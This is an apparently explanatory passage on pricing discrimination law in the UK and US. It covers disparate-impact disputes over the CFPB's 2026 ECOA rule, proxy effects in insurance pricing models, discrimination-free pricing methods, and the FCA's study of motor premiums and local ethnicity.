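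The National Fair Housing Alliance, another non-profit and two companies that help lenders test for discrimination sued on 27 May 2026. They argue that Congress intended ECOA to cover disparate impact (Mayer Brown, 2026). Regulation B's past wording supports them. For decades it cited the legislative record and stated that Congress had meant to apply the effects test from employment law to lending. The National Fair Housing Alliance (2026) describes the new rule as a reversal of 50 years of protection.

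Both arguments are plausible, and the courts will have to choose between them. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) calls it unclear whether they will agree with the CFPB. Since 2024, judges have had to interpret statutes for themselves instead of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading. Claimants generally have five years to sue under ECOA, so a lender that stops checking its prices for unequal effects could have to defend loans it is making now if a court or a later administration rejects the CFPB's reading.

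Disparate treatment, or intentional discrimination, remains illegal whatever happens to the rule. It includes a lender picking an apparently neutral factor in order to charge one race more.

The FTC's 2026 proposal on personalised pricing does little to address discrimination. None of its seven examples involves a price set by race, religion or sex. Two involve people who may be disabled, a housebound delivery customer and a seriously ill passenger, but the FTC objects only to the secrecy. A delivery company that told customers it charges disabled people more would meet the disclosure standard but still break the Americans with Disabilities Act.

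### Should unequal effects be enough?

The case for disparate-impact liability is stronger for algorithms than for salespeople. A court can examine a salesperson's motive, but software has none, and the people who built it may never have considered race. If customers had to prove intent, a company could charge one group more for years and avoid liability by not checking. The doctrine also makes companies look for alternatives, because under the usual American test, a lender that shows a business need for a practice can still lose if the claimant identifies another that meets the same need with a smaller gap between groups.

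The main objection to disparate-impact liability is that almost any useful pricing factor will produce a gap for some group, because groups differ in income, credit history and where they live for reasons no single company controls. A company that fears a lawsuit may respond by adjusting its prices according to race, which would itself be disparate treatment. Trump's order makes a version of this argument, claiming that the doctrine all but forces businesses to engage in racial balancing.

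British and American law both let a company justify a price gap, so a gap alone does not make it liable and this objection is not decisive. The disagreement is largely about how hard it should be to justify a gap and who should pay for doing so. This can be expensive, especially for a small lender that has to hire statisticians to defend an ordinary credit score.

It also matters whether the gap comes from the part of the price that covers default risk or from the markup. If a lender had to ignore a real difference in defaults, it would lose money on some loans and have to charge other borrowers more or lend less. But a lender that charges one group more because its members rarely compare offers can stop and still profit on every loan. The dealers' markups were of this second kind, so the objection that disparate impact rules penalise accurate risk pricing is weak in those cases.

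### State rules

Most states ban discrimination by businesses open to the public, and many go further than federal law. New York's Human Rights Law covers race, sex, disability, sexual orientation and several other traits. A New York shop that used data about customers' race or sex to charge some more than others would break that law even if it displayed the notice the state requires for algorithmic prices. Under New York City's human rights law, a business is also liable for a neutral practice that disproportionately harms a protected group, unless the practice has a significant relationship to a significant business objective.

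In one of the clearest rulings on prices, California's supreme court held in 1985 that car washes and a nightclub had broken the state's Unruh Civil Rights Act by giving women discounts. Claims under the Act usually require intentional discrimination, so the Act is more useful against an explicit "ladies' day" discount than against a pricing algorithm.

State officials have also kept bringing cases about lending. In July 2025, three months after Trump's order, the student lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle claims by Massachusetts' attorney general. She alleged that the company failed to test its underwriting model for disparate impact. The model used the average loan default rate at an applicant's college, which she said disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants in both approvals and loan terms. Earnest denied wrongdoing.

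#### Insurance

American insurance law gives discrimination yet another meaning. States typically forbid premiums that are "unfairly discriminatory", which traditionally means charging different amounts to people who present the same risk, whether or not a protected characteristic is involved. Since 2014 regulators in Maryland, Ohio, California and other states have told insurers that they may not raise a premium because a customer is unlikely to shop around. Those states are stricter than the FCA, which still allows insurers to set different margins for different customers.

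This traditional test offers little protection against unequal effects, because an insurer can pass it by showing that its prices match the risk. Colorado passed a broader law in 2021 that covers insurers' use of algorithms, predictive models and outside data, such as credit scores, purchasing habits and location. An insurer discriminates unfairly if its use of one of these correlates with a protected characteristic and leads to a disproportionately negative outcome for people with that characteristic, beyond what the insurer's losses and costs reasonably explain. The state began with governance rules for life insurers in 2023 and extended them to car and health insurers in October 2025.

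Suppose drivers in one ethnic group pay $200 more on average than other drivers, and cost the insurer $150 more in claims and expenses. On a simple reading of Colorado's test, the insurer could use those higher costs to justify $150 of the difference but would have to explain the other $50. A British court would probably take much the same approach, accepting risk as a justification and concentrating on the rest of the price.

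New York's insurance regulator issued similar guidance in 2024. It expects insurers to check whether their models and outside data disproportionately harm a protected group. An insurer that finds such harm should have a legitimate explanation and look for a less discriminatory alternative.

### A price set by postcode

Suppose a British motor insurer adds £60 to every premium in one neighbourhood and nothing in another. The insurer has 1,000 customers in each. In the first, 600 are from minority ethnic backgrounds and 400 are white; in the second, 100 are from minority ethnic backgrounds and 900 are white. Across both neighbourhoods, minority ethnic customers pay an average surcharge of about £51 and white customers about £18, although the insurer has no data on anybody's ethnicity.

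Pricing insurance by neighbourhood is not direct discrimination unless the insurer chose the neighbourhood because of who lives there. An industry spokesman defending insurers, quoted in The Independent, said that two people of different ethnicities in the same postcode will pay the same premium, all else being equal. This is a good defence against a claim of direct discrimination, but it does not answer a claim of indirect discrimination, which always concerns a rule that applies to everyone alike.

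The insurer would therefore have to justify the surcharge. If £45 of it covers higher expected claims, the insurer has a legitimate aim, but a court could ask whether the driver's own record or a locked garage would predict the risk as well with a smaller price gap. If the insurer charges the other £15 because people in the neighbourhood rarely switch insurer, that part will be much harder to defend.

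White residents who pay the insurer's surcharge could claim too. Since January 2024, section 19A of the Equality Act has let people sue if a rule puts them at substantively the same disadvantage as a protected group to which they do not belong. The idea comes from a European case in which a shopkeeper in a mainly Roma district of Bulgaria, who was not Roma, complained that the electricity company had put the meters there about six metres up, out of reach. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *UK same disadvantage indirect discrimination claims* reports that a British appeal tribunal has since ruled that the Equality Act allowed such claims even before 2024.

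A similar dispute has arisen over car insurance. The charity Citizens Advice found that people of colour who came to it for debt advice in 2021 spent £250 a year more on car insurance than white clients. Writing for the charity, Cook and Mendes da Costa (2023) argue in *What to do about discriminatory pricing* that the gap may be indirect discrimination, and that insurers must justify it with data rather than plausible theories about crime or parking. According to Insurance Times, the Association of British Insurers replied that premiums depend on individual risk and that ethnicity plays no part.

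The FCA asked major motor insurers how they checked that their prices were lawful, and saw no sign of illegal discrimination in their answers. Its economists then examined the prices. In *Motor Insurance Pricing and Local Area Ethnicity in England and Wales*, Barakov, Barrett and colleagues report that a price gap of almost £300 in Luton fell to £28 after they allowed for expected claims and other factors. If a court accepted expected claims as a justification, most of the gap would be lawful. The economists could not fully explain the remaining £28 because they did not have the insurers' algorithms.

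The answer also depends on the product and the place:

| Who sets the price by postcode | Main law | Can a claim rest on unequal effects alone? |
|---|---|---|
| British insurer or grocer | Equality Act 2010 | Yes, unless the company justifies the price |
| US car lender | ECOA | Disputed since the CFPB's 2026 rule |
| US grocer | Section 1981 | No, the customer must prove intent |
| New York City grocer | City human rights law | Yes, unless the price serves a significant business objective |
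| Colorado car insurer | 2021 insurance law | Yes, if losses and costs do not explain the effect |

In 2015 the news organisation ProPublica found that the Princeton Review was charging between $6,600 and $8,400 for the same online tutoring package, depending on the customer's ZIP code. Asian customers were almost twice as likely as others to see a higher price. The company said that it set prices by region, according to its costs and the competition, and that any effect on Asian customers was incidental. That explanation would probably defeat a claim under Section 1981 unless customers could show it was false. Under the Equality Act, the company would also have had to show why it needed to charge more for online tutoring in some places than in others.

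## Checking what goes in: personal data and proxies

A company can usually give a regulator a list of the data its pricing system uses. A British insurer whose list leaves out ethnicity has avoided the most obvious kind of direct discrimination. But the list may still include a proxy, which is permitted data, such as a postcode, that carries information about a protected characteristic.

### What regulators ask about inputs

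In 2018, just before the market study that led to its ban on price walking, the FCA examined data from 18 firms that sold home insurance and held more than 100 meetings with their pricing staff. Its report, *Pricing practices in the retail general insurance sector* (2018), found no evidence of direct discrimination. But it did find that firms were using datasets, some bought from other companies, that might contain factors related to race or ethnicity.

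Some firms had decided not to use such data. Others told the FCA that they could use it because doing so was a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. That defence applies only to indirect discrimination. If one of a supplier's numbered "lifestyle groups" of households turns out to be based on ethnicity, an insurer that charged this group more would be discriminating directly. The insurer therefore has to know how the groups were made before it can tell whether it has a defence.

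When the FCA asked firms how they made sure that the data they bought did not lead to discrimination, many had to contact the supplier before they could answer. Some had done no checks of their own and relied on the supplier to obey the law. The FCA had expected firms to settle these questions before putting the data into a pricing model.

Andrew Bailey, then the FCA's chief executive, wrote to the heads of insurance firms on the day the review came out. His letter, FCA (2018), listed the direct or indirect use of data "relating to or derived from protected characteristics" as one of three main concerns. He told firms to act immediately and be ready to show what they had done. The FCA now marks the review as historical, but the Equality Act still applies, as does the newer Consumer Duty.

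Barakov and colleagues report that when the FCA later questioned major motor insurers about discrimination, the insurers said they neither collect data on race or ethnicity nor use it in pricing. In the United States, the FTC's 2026 orders require ride-hailing and delivery companies to document their inputs.

Insurance Post's *Exploring the ethnicity penalty in insurance* quotes a stronger version of the insurers' answer from Direct Line, which said it collects no ethnicity data, "so the ethnicity of a customer cannot impact on the price". Direct Line may well collect no such data, but it does not follow that ethnicity cannot affect the price.

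### Why leaving the trait out is not enough

The two neighbourhoods in the postcode example have 1,000 customers each, and 60 per cent of customers in the first and 10 per cent in the second are from minority ethnic backgrounds. This time, an insurer with no data on ethnicity charges £120 in the first area and £100 in the second. The 700 minority customers pay an average of (600 × 120 + 100 × 100)/700, or about £117. The other 1,300 pay an average of (400 × 120 + 900 × 100)/1,300, or about £106.

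This gap could have two different causes. The first area may have worse roads and more theft, so that every driver there costs the insurer £120 and every driver in the second area costs £100, whatever their ethnicity. Alternatively, the area may make no difference to what a driver costs. If minority drivers cost £136 and other drivers £96 wherever they live (both figures are invented), the average cost is 0.6 × 136 + 0.4 × 96 = £120 in the first area and 0.1 × 136 + 0.9 × 96 = £100 in the second.

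A model that uses only area and claims data will set the same two prices in both cases. In the second case, it charges for ethnicity through the postcode, and does so inaccurately. A white driver in the first area pays £24 more than they cost to insure, only because of who their neighbours are.

Real pricing models use many inputs, and many weak signals together can identify a trait quite well. A customer from the first area has a 60 per cent chance of belonging to the minority group, or odds of 3 to 2. If the customer's make of car is twice as common among minority customers as among others, the odds double to 6 to 2, or 75 per cent. If the same is true of their email provider and the time of day they asked for a quote, the odds rise to 24 to 2, or 92 per cent. This assumes the signals are unrelated to one another within each group. In practice they overlap, so each adds less, but a model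 may have hundreds of them.

A pricing model can pick up ethnicity without being told to estimate it. If ethnicity is linked to claims, or to how readily people switch insurer, any combination of inputs that tracks ethnicity will improve the forecast, and training will give that combination weight. The same inputs may also feed the demand model, which helps set the insurer's margin. An insurer that removed every proxy from its claims forecast could therefore still charge margins that vary with ethnicity.

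In *A Literature Review on Bias in Supervised Machine Learning*, written for the FCA, Bogiatzis-Gibbons, Charles and colleagues (2024) consider it unlikely that a company can prevent bias just by leaving the trait out, an approach known as "fairness through unawareness". In one of their examples, Amazon offered same-day delivery in American ZIP codes where many people already subscribed to its Prime service. That left out many majority-Black neighbourhoods, whose residents were likely to be paying the same price for a worse service. They also cite research on American credit scoring, which found that more complex models disadvantaged minority borrowers. This was partly because the models inferred race and partly because they measured each borrower's risk more accurately, and only the first of these is a proxy effect.

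There is some evidence that proxies affect insurance prices too. Bayes Business School's *Insurers and regulators must stamp out discrimination in insurance pricing* describes an analysis of a portfolio of motor policies. Under standard pricing models, young members of one minority ethnic group would be charged more than if ethnicity had no direct or indirect influence on prices. Because the analysis covers only one portfolio and concerns what standard models would charge, it does not show how common the problem is.

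### Testing the inputs

The simplest test is to try to predict the trait from the inputs. In the two-area example, guessing that every customer was white would be right 65 per cent of the time. Guessing "minority" in the first area and "white" in the second would be right 75 per cent of the time, so the area carries information about ethnicity. Testing inputs one at a time can miss a great deal, since the car, the email provider and the time of day each reveal little alone but may reveal more together.

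Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues point out that a link between an input and a trait is necessary for bias but not sufficient, because the input must also affect the model's predictions. An analyst can therefore run the same test on the model's output. Adversarial debiasing builds this test into training. A second model, the adversary, is trained to predict each person's trait from the first model's predictions, and the first model is penalised whenever the adversary predicts accurately. The reviewers count this among the more promising methods.

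Removing a suspect input and retraining the model is easier to explain to a regulator but often ineffective. If an insurer drops the postcode, the model may give more weight to the car and the email provider. Removing every input linked to ethnicity would solve that problem but would make the forecasts much less accurate.

Another option is to adjust an input so that it no longer differs between groups. For example, an insurer could rescale credit scores so that the median customer in each ethnic group has the same adjusted score. This keeps some of the score's useful information, but Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues list three drawbacks. The adjusted scores are hard to explain, people may think it unfair to treat the same raw score differently in different groups, and the insurer has to know the ethnicity of every new customer. In Britain the second drawback might also be a legal one, because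 a customer's ethnicity would directly change the score used to set their price.

The reviewers' preferred measure of bias is conditional demographic disparity, which compares groups only after matching people on characteristics that a company may legitimately consider. A lender, for example, would check whether equal proportions of men and women got loans among applicants with jobs and similar credit histories. The result depends heavily on which characteristics the analyst chooses to match. In the two-area example, the gap would vanish if the analyst matched customers by area, because everyone in the same area pays the same price. This would happen even if area were only a proxy for ethnicity. The reviewers accept that the choice needs careful thought, and present their work as a contribution to debate rather than as guidance for firms.

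They also found mixed evidence on how much accuracy a company loses by reducing bias. One study found negligible losses in education, criminal justice and housing safety, while another found that accuracy tended to fall when researchers tried to remove bias on several traits and measures at once. Reducing bias on one trait can also increase it on another. For example, a lender that equalised approval rates between racial groups might rely more on income and so approve fewer women.

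### Averaging the trait out of the price

None of these tests can distinguish between the two explanations for the £120 and £100 prices. To do that, an analyst has to compare the claims of minority and white drivers within the same area. *Discrimination-free insurance pricing* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2022) turns this comparison into a method for setting prices.

Let x stand for everything the insurer may use, such as the area, and d for the protected trait. Write μ(x, d) for the expected claims of a customer with both. An insurer that ignores the trait charges the average claims of everyone with the same x, which equals

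price ignoring the trait = sum over d of μ(x, d) × P(d | x),

where P(d | x) is the share of group d *among customers with that x*. This share is how the proxy gets in. In the first area it is 60 per cent for minority customers and in the second it is 10 per cent, so the price changes with the ethnic mix even if nothing else does. Lindholm and colleagues replace it with the group's share among *all* customers:

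"discrimination-free" price = sum over d of μ(x, d) × P(d).

In the two-area example, minority customers make up 35 per cent of all customers. If ethnicity explains the whole difference in claims, the new price is 0.35 × 136 + 0.65 × 96 = £110 in both areas. If the areas themselves explain it, the prices stay at £120 and £100, and minority customers still pay more on average. The formula removes only the part of a price difference that comes from inferring the trait.

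Their own example is a health insurer that may charge smokers more but may not charge by sex. They use invented data on 589 customers, in which women claim more than men and 85 per cent of smokers are women. If each claim costs £1,000, the expected claims and prices are:

| | Women's claims | Men's claims | Price ignoring sex | "Discrimination-free" price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoker | £241 | £167 | £229 | £200 |
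| Non-smoker | £214 | £159 | £176 | £184 |

When the insurer ignores sex, smoking appears to add £53 to the cost of a customer, but it adds only £27 among women and £7 among men. Most of the £53 arises because smokers are mostly women, who cost more to insure. Smoking adds £16 to the adjusted price.

The insurer uses sex to build the model but not to set an individual's price, so a man and a woman who both smoke pay the same £200. The method works with any claims model, from a simple regression to a neural network.

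### Objections to the adjusted price

The adjusted prices may not add up to the cost of claims. In the smoking example, they bring in £110,770 to pay claims of £112,000. Lindholm and colleagues fix this fairly easily by raising the weight on women's claims from 44.8 to 48.3 per cent. In a larger simulation, the shortfall was only about 0.2 per cent.

A more basic objection is that the name overstates what the method does. Women in the example still pay about 4 per cent more than men on average, because more of them smoke, compared with about 13 per cent more when the insurer ignores sex. The same four researchers concede in *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing* (2022) that a price free of proxy discrimination can fail all three of the most popular tests of fairness between groups. The method also does not always favour the group the law is trying to protect. If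 women claimed more but smoked less than men, ignoring sex would understate the cost of smoking, and the correction would raise smokers' prices.

The formula also does not settle whether a price is lawful, because it addresses only whether one piece of data stands in for another. An insurer that used it would remove an effect that is very hard to justify, but might still have to defend charging more to smokers or to people in certain areas. Lindholm and colleagues do not claim that their definitions match any country's law.

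Other researchers define fairness differently, as multicalibration, which requires that the customers in each group who pay a given premium cost that much in claims on average. The £200 premium fails this test because women who smoke cost £241 and men who smoke cost £167. *Balance and Fairness through Multicalibration in Nonlife Insurance Pricing* (2026) shows that a premium can generally pass only if it depends on the sensitive trait, which a ban on using the trait forbids. An insurer therefore cannot satisfy both definitions unless the groups happen to cost the same at each premium.

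The conflict between accuracy and equal treatment also arises when insurers group customers into price classes. In *Risk Adequacy and Anti-Discrimination in Insurance Pricing*, Hansen, Weber and Wüthrich (2026) work out how similar the ethnic or sex mix of different classes can be while everybody still pays the price of their own risk. Making the classes any more alike means charging some people the wrong amount for their risk. If the insurer in the two-area example merged the areas and charged everyone £110, nobody could infer anything about ethnicity from the price. But if the first area is more dangerous, its residents would pay £10 too little and everyone in the second area £10 too much. Drivers in the second area might then leave for an insurer that still charged £100.

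Hansen and colleagues also find that two ways of dividing customers can look equally good on ethnic mix but require very different departures from risk-based prices to give each group the same result. A regulator that checked only the mix would miss this difference.

Most methods handle one trait at a time, but an insurer has to comply with the law on several. *Discrimination-insensitive pricing* (2026) proposes a way to combine the adjustments for different traits into a single price. As more traits are included, however, fewer customers share any particular combination, and the estimate of what those customers cost becomes less reliable.

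### The data that insurers avoid holding

An insurer needs to know the protected trait of at least some of its customers to calculate the adjusted price, and to run nearly every test described above. If it collects no ethnicity data, it can truthfully tell the FCA that it does not use any, but it can't find out whether its model uses other data as a proxy for ethnicity. It will also struggle to monitor outcomes for different ethnic groups, as the Consumer Duty expects. Collecting the data would let it check, but it would have to persuade customers that it won't use their answers against them.

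Customers may reasonably wonder why a car insurer wants to know their religion. Lindholm and colleagues warn that people may find such questions intrusive and answer untruthfully, which would make the test unreliable. Insurers may also worry that they will have to justify any gap they find. An insurer that never looks has nothing to disclose, so it has an incentive not to check. The FCA's questions to motor insurers did little to remove that incentive, since the regulator seems to have accepted "we do not collect it" as part of the answer.

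UK data protection law makes collection harder but does not forbid it. Ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation are "special category" data, which a company may use only if it meets an extra legal condition. Sex and age are not in this category, so insurers can more easily test their prices for differences by sex or age. For several of the special categories, including ethnicity, the Data Protection Act 2018 provides a condition for monitoring whether different groups receive equal treatment. The company may not use the data to make decisions about a particular person, and people can tell it to stop using theirs. This condition seems to cover an insurer that only checks its prices. Lindholm and colleagues' method also uses ethnicity to build the pricing model, although no customer's own ethnicity affects their price, and it is less clear that the condition covers this use.

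The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) treats non-discrimination as part of fairness in data protection law, according to its *What about fairness, bias and discrimination?*, so data protection law and discrimination law are not meant to conflict. But the ICO's position on inferred traits could subject a test for discrimination to stricter rules than the pricing model being tested. Inside Global Tech's *UK ICO Updates Guidance on Artificial Intelligence and Data Protection* (2023) explains that whether an inference counts as special category data depends on how certain it is and whether the company draws it deliberately. An analyst who estimates customers' ethnicity to look for discrimination is drawing that inference deliberately, while a company whose pricing model reproduces ethnicity by accident may not be.

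### Estimating ethnicity from names and areas

Companies that lack data on a trait can estimate it from a proxy. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), then the UK government's advisory body on data ethics, suggested using proxies in this way purely for monitoring. *Enabling responsible access to demographic data for algorithmic bias detection* (CDEI, 2022) gives the example of a company that guesses customers' sex from their names and then compares the prices men and women pay. Some guesses will be wrong, but the company needs only a reasonable estimate for its customers as a whole.

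Analysts often estimate ethnicity by combining a surname with an address. Suppose a surname is four times as common among minority customers as among others. In an area where the odds of belonging to the minority group are 3 to 2, having that surname raises them to 12 to 2, a probability of 86 per cent. In an area where the odds are 1 to 9, it raises them to 4 to 9, or 31 per cent. When calculating average prices, an analyst would count a customer with that surname as 0.86 of a minority customer in the first area and 0.31 in the second.

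Surnames indicate race more reliably for some groups than for others. Many Black Britons of Caribbean descent share surnames with white Britons, so a test based on names could miss a gap that affects them. People also change their names when they marry. Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues regard estimation as an option only for sex and race, which leaves out disability, religion and sexual orientation.

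Some analysts use the area alone, as the FCA's economists did in their 2025 study of motor insurance. They matched each policy to census figures for a neighbourhood of about 1,000 to 3,000 people. This avoids guessing anybody's ethnicity, but it can't detect price differences between ethnic groups within a neighbourhood. Suppose the insurer's other inputs lead it to charge minority customers £124 and white customers £114 in the first area. The average there is still £120, so the area-based estimate of the gap across the two areas is still £11, although the true gap is about £16.

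### Working with less data

An insurer may not need to know every customer's protected traits. *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2022) presents a neural network that needs this information for only some customers. The network takes only permitted data as input, produces a separate claims forecast for each group, and learns to predict the protected trait where it is missing. In tests on synthetic data, it did much better than a model that discarded customers with missing data. An insurer could perhaps ask only a sample of volunteers for their ethnicity.

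A second approach is to add random errors to the data. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) applies this idea to Lindholm and colleagues' price. Suppose 35 per cent of customers belong to a minority group, and a computer reverses a quarter of all customers' answers about membership at random before the insurer sees them. The insurer will see 0.35 × 0.75 + 0.65 × 0.25 = 42.5 per cent recorded as members. It knows the error rate, so it can work backwards to 35 per cent, but it can't be sure whether any one person is a member. The errors make the estimates less precise, so this approach suits a large insurer better than a small one.

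A third party could also hold the data and run the tests. In a UK government survey, *Demographic Data Survey Full Report*, most respondents said they would be comfortable sharing demographic data with an outside organisation that helps companies check the fairness of their systems. They were least comfortable sharing identifiable data about their sexuality with a large technology company. People may be less willing to share data when an insurer asks for it, but the survey suggests that they care a good deal about who holds it.

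Where nobody can collect or estimate a trait, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues found only two partial substitutes. Companies could share what they know about which inputs tend to act as proxies, or have analysts check a model's rules for ones likely to cause bias. Both rely on judgement, and the reviewers warn that bias can come from technical choices that look neutral. An analyst might well notice a rule about postcodes but overlook one that combines an email provider with the time of day.

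## Checking what comes out: unequal prices and unequal risk

A regulator can also compare the prices that different groups pay. This does not require knowing which inputs produced the prices, so it works even if the algorithm is secret. But some groups cost more to insure than others, so a gap in insurance prices may come from unequal risk, unequal treatment or both.

### The "ethnicity penalty"

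In March 2022 the charity Citizens Advice reported that people of colour were paying an "ethnicity penalty" on car insurance. Part of its evidence was the £250-a-year gap among its debt clients, calculated from the budgets of 18,000 people. The rest came from 649 mystery shops carried out in summer 2021 by the consultancy Europe Economics, which collected quotes for six invented customers at eight postcodes and kept most details, such as job and claims history, the same. In postcodes where more than half the residents were people of colour, quotes were at least £280 a year higher than in the postcode with the fewest people of colour.

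The mystery shopping is good evidence that the address changed the price, because little else about the customers differed, but it is weaker evidence of why. Citizens Advice checked whether crime, deprivation, road accidents or population density could account for the gap, and concluded that they could not. The average quote in one low-crime area with mostly residents of colour was more than double that in a largely white area with much more crime. But an insurer's costs also depend on things these figures don't cover, such as what local garages charge and how many people claim for injuries after a collision. Eight postcodes are too few to separate so many possible causes.

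The charity also estimated that people of colour could be paying £213 million a year too much. To reach that figure, it assumed that the gap of about £280 applied in every English area with a similar ethnic mix. About 26 per cent of people of colour live in such areas, compared with 2 per cent of white people. White residents of these areas pay the higher prices too, and they number about 840,000, alongside 1.9 million people of colour, according to the charity's figures.

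Citizens Advice has since repeated the debt-client analysis. In *Discriminatory Pricing*, Hann, Lynn and colleagues (2023) used the budgets of people the charity had helped in 2022. After allowing for age, gender and income, they estimated that people of colour paid an average of £864 a year and white people £616. The gap was largest for Black clients, at £297, and smallest for Asian clients, at £215. In the charity's 2024 analysis of 20,495 clients, which also allowed for disability, the overall gap was £307.

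These clients are not typical drivers. In the 2022 data, their average income was just under £18,000, and they paid well above the average premium that insurers report. The 2023 regression included nothing about clients' cars, driving records or addresses, and unsurprisingly explained only about a fifth of the variation in what they paid. The charity had no data on claims in any of these years, so it could not tell how much of the gap reflected differences in the cost of insuring people.

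Insurers emphasised this. Insurance Post's *Citizens Advice sounds alarm on car insurance ethnicity penalty* reports the industry's reply, which quotes the charity's admission that its research was exploratory and "cannot definitively identify what is driving this trend". The criticism is fair, but the insurers held the claims data that could have identified the cause.

### Three ways to measure a gap

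The raw price gap is the difference between the average prices two groups pay. The risk-adjusted gap is the difference that remains when an analyst compares customers with similar expected claims costs. The margin over expected cost is the amount an insurer charges above expected claims, and it is often called a loading when expressed as a percentage of those claims.

Suppose an insurer expects to pay £400 in claims on a typical policy in one area and £600 in another. It charges £500 in the first area and £760 in the second, a raw gap of £260. In the first area, the insurer adds £100 to expected claims, a loading of 25 per cent. The same loading in the second area would give a premium of £600 × 1.25 = £750, so only £10 of the gap remains after adjusting for risk. The actual loading in the second area is about 26.7 per cent.

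The unexplained gap is £10 only if the loading, the part of the premium that doesn't cover claims, should rise in proportion to claims. Some costs, such as running a call centre, may be much the same for every policy. If the whole £100 in the first area covered such costs, the second area's premium should be £700, and the unexplained gap would be £60. An analyst has to know what the loading pays for to decide whether the gap is £10, £60 or something in between.

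### The FCA's study of motor premiums

The FCA had the claims data that Citizens Advice lacked. It published its study in December 2025, on the same day as the final report of the government's Motor Insurance Taskforce, according to LexisNexis's *Daily financial services regulation* (2025). Barakov and colleagues reused the motor insurance records that the FCA had collected to evaluate its ban on price walking.

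The analysis started with 12.6 million records, each covering one policy in one year between 2019 and early 2024. After 18 data quality checks, 6.1 million remained. The checks removed cancelled policies, policies covering several cars, and policies outside England and Wales. The most common failure, affecting 3.7 million records, was a negative expected claims cost. No insurer forecasts negative claims, so these values were presumably errors or codes for missing data. If a few firms supplied most of these records, those firms' customers are largely absent from the results.

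None of the records included ethnicity, so the economists used the share of minority ethnic residents in each customer's census neighbourhood. They combined all minority groups into one because some were too small to analyse separately at that level.

Average premiums rose with this share, and so did expected and actual claims. To see whether the rise in claims explained the rise in premiums, the economists ran a regression, which estimates how much each factor contributes when the others stay the same. Barakov, Barrett and colleagues, in *Annexes for Motor Insurance Pricing and Local Area Ethnicity in England and Wales*, give the full results. Leaving out the other factors, the equation is:

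log(premium) = constant + 0.832 × log(expected claims cost) + 0.178 × minority share.

The other factors were the customer's age group, how long they had held the policy, whether it renewed automatically, the insurer and type of policy, and whether the area was urban or rural. The model also included a separate general price level for each neighbourhood. Together these explained about 83 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of premiums.

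The figure 0.832 means that when expected claims rise by 1 per cent, the premium rises by about 0.83 per cent. With a constant percentage loading, the figure would be 1. In the two-area example, expected claims are 50 per cent higher in the second area, so the FCA's equation predicts a premium about 40 per cent higher, or £701. That leaves £59 of the price gap unexplained, compared with £10 under a constant loading. Because the FCA's method attributes less of a gap to risk, it is a fairly demanding test for insurers.

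The figure 0.178 measures the gap that remains. It implies that a neighbourhood where everyone was from a minority ethnic background would pay about 19 per cent more than an entirely white one, with expected claims and the other factors equal. Few places are close to either extreme, so Barakov and colleagues also estimated the unexplained gap for seven cities and districts:

| Place | Minority share | Average premium | Unexplained gap published by the FCA | Gap implied by 0.178 |
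|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ipswich | 6% | £356 | £4 | £4 |
| Milton Keynes | 19% | £455 | £12 | £15 |
| Bradford | 21% | £543 | £13 | £20 |
| Bristol | 22% | £515 | £14 | £20 |
| Brixton | 35% | £635 | £22 | £38 |
| West London | 38% | £767 | £24 | £50 |
| Luton | 43% | £627 | £28 | £46 |

The FCA's most prominent example was Luton, where a raw gap of almost £300 fell to £28. The last column applies the regression coefficient to each place's minority share, which gives £46 for Luton. The two sets of figures agree for Ipswich but diverge as the minority share rises, and neither the study nor its annexes explain why. The discrepancy matters for anyone quoting the £28, but the main result holds because £46 is still only about 15 per cent of the raw gap.

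The remaining gap is statistically significant (unlikely to be due to chance), but with 6.1 million records even a trivial gap would be, so its size is more informative. Other gaps in the same regression are larger. Customers who had held a policy for at least 25 years paid about a third more than new customers with the same expected claims cost. The records start three years before the ban on price walking, which probably explains some of this difference.

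After allowing for insurers' own forecasts of risk, drivers aged 31 to 65 also paid about 13 per cent less than those under 25, or roughly £130 less on the younger group's average premium of £1,019. Insurers may price by age if the evidence on risk supports it, but they would need evidence beyond those forecasts to justify this difference.

### How far to trust the insurers' forecasts

Expected claims cost is the main component of a premium, so premiums are expected to follow it closely. The FCA's regression is good evidence that insurers were not, on average, adding much larger margins in areas with more minority residents, but it can't show that their forecasts of claims costs were right.

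Suppose the insurer in the two-area example forecasts claims accurately in the first area, but predicts that customers in the second will cost £600 when they actually cost £540. A 25 per cent loading on the true cost would give a premium of £675, leaving an unexplained gap of £85. An analyst who trusted the forecast would have missed £75 of that gap.

To check for this, Barakov and colleagues compared the forecasts with what insurers had paid. The forecasts were higher on average, partly because some claims were still open and some forecasts may have included expenses. The important question is whether the gap was larger in areas with many minority residents. In pounds, the gap was roughly the same across most areas, but as a percentage of the forecast it fell as the minority share of residents rose.

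This makes bias against minority areas less likely. If cost forecasts of £400 and £600 for two areas are both £100 too high, the insurer has overestimated the true cost by 33 per cent in the cheaper area and by 20 per cent in the other. Customers in the cheaper area would therefore have more reason to complain.

But the records of actual claims were poor. In 53 per cent of cases, the amount was zero or missing, and the FCA often could not tell whether a zero meant the customer had not claimed or the insurer had not reported the claim, so it could not rerun the regression with actual claims in place of forecasts. When it removed the zeros, payments rose faster than forecasts as the minority share increased, which again favours the insurers. However, removing the zeros leaves only the size of claims, and the forecasts also depend on how often people claim.

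The comparison is also least clear in the tenth of neighbourhoods with the largest minority shares. The difference in pounds widened slightly there, which the FCA attributed mainly to a few extreme values. About half or more of the residents in these neighbourhoods are from minority ethnic backgrounds, and Citizens Advice's mystery shoppers had found the highest quotes in areas like these.

Even a perfectly accurate forecast for an area would not rule out the proxy effect. An analyst who uses the forecast to measure risk in a regression also counts any proxies in the forecast as risk.

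### What the averages may hide

The FCA may have been able to compare the prices individuals paid, rather than only comparing areas. To check whether its records were representative, it matched them to respondents in Financial Lives, its survey of UK adults, which asks about ethnicity. The study reports the ethnic mix of the matched customers but not what they paid. Perhaps there were too few of them to analyse, but even a rough comparison would have been a useful check on the results for areas.

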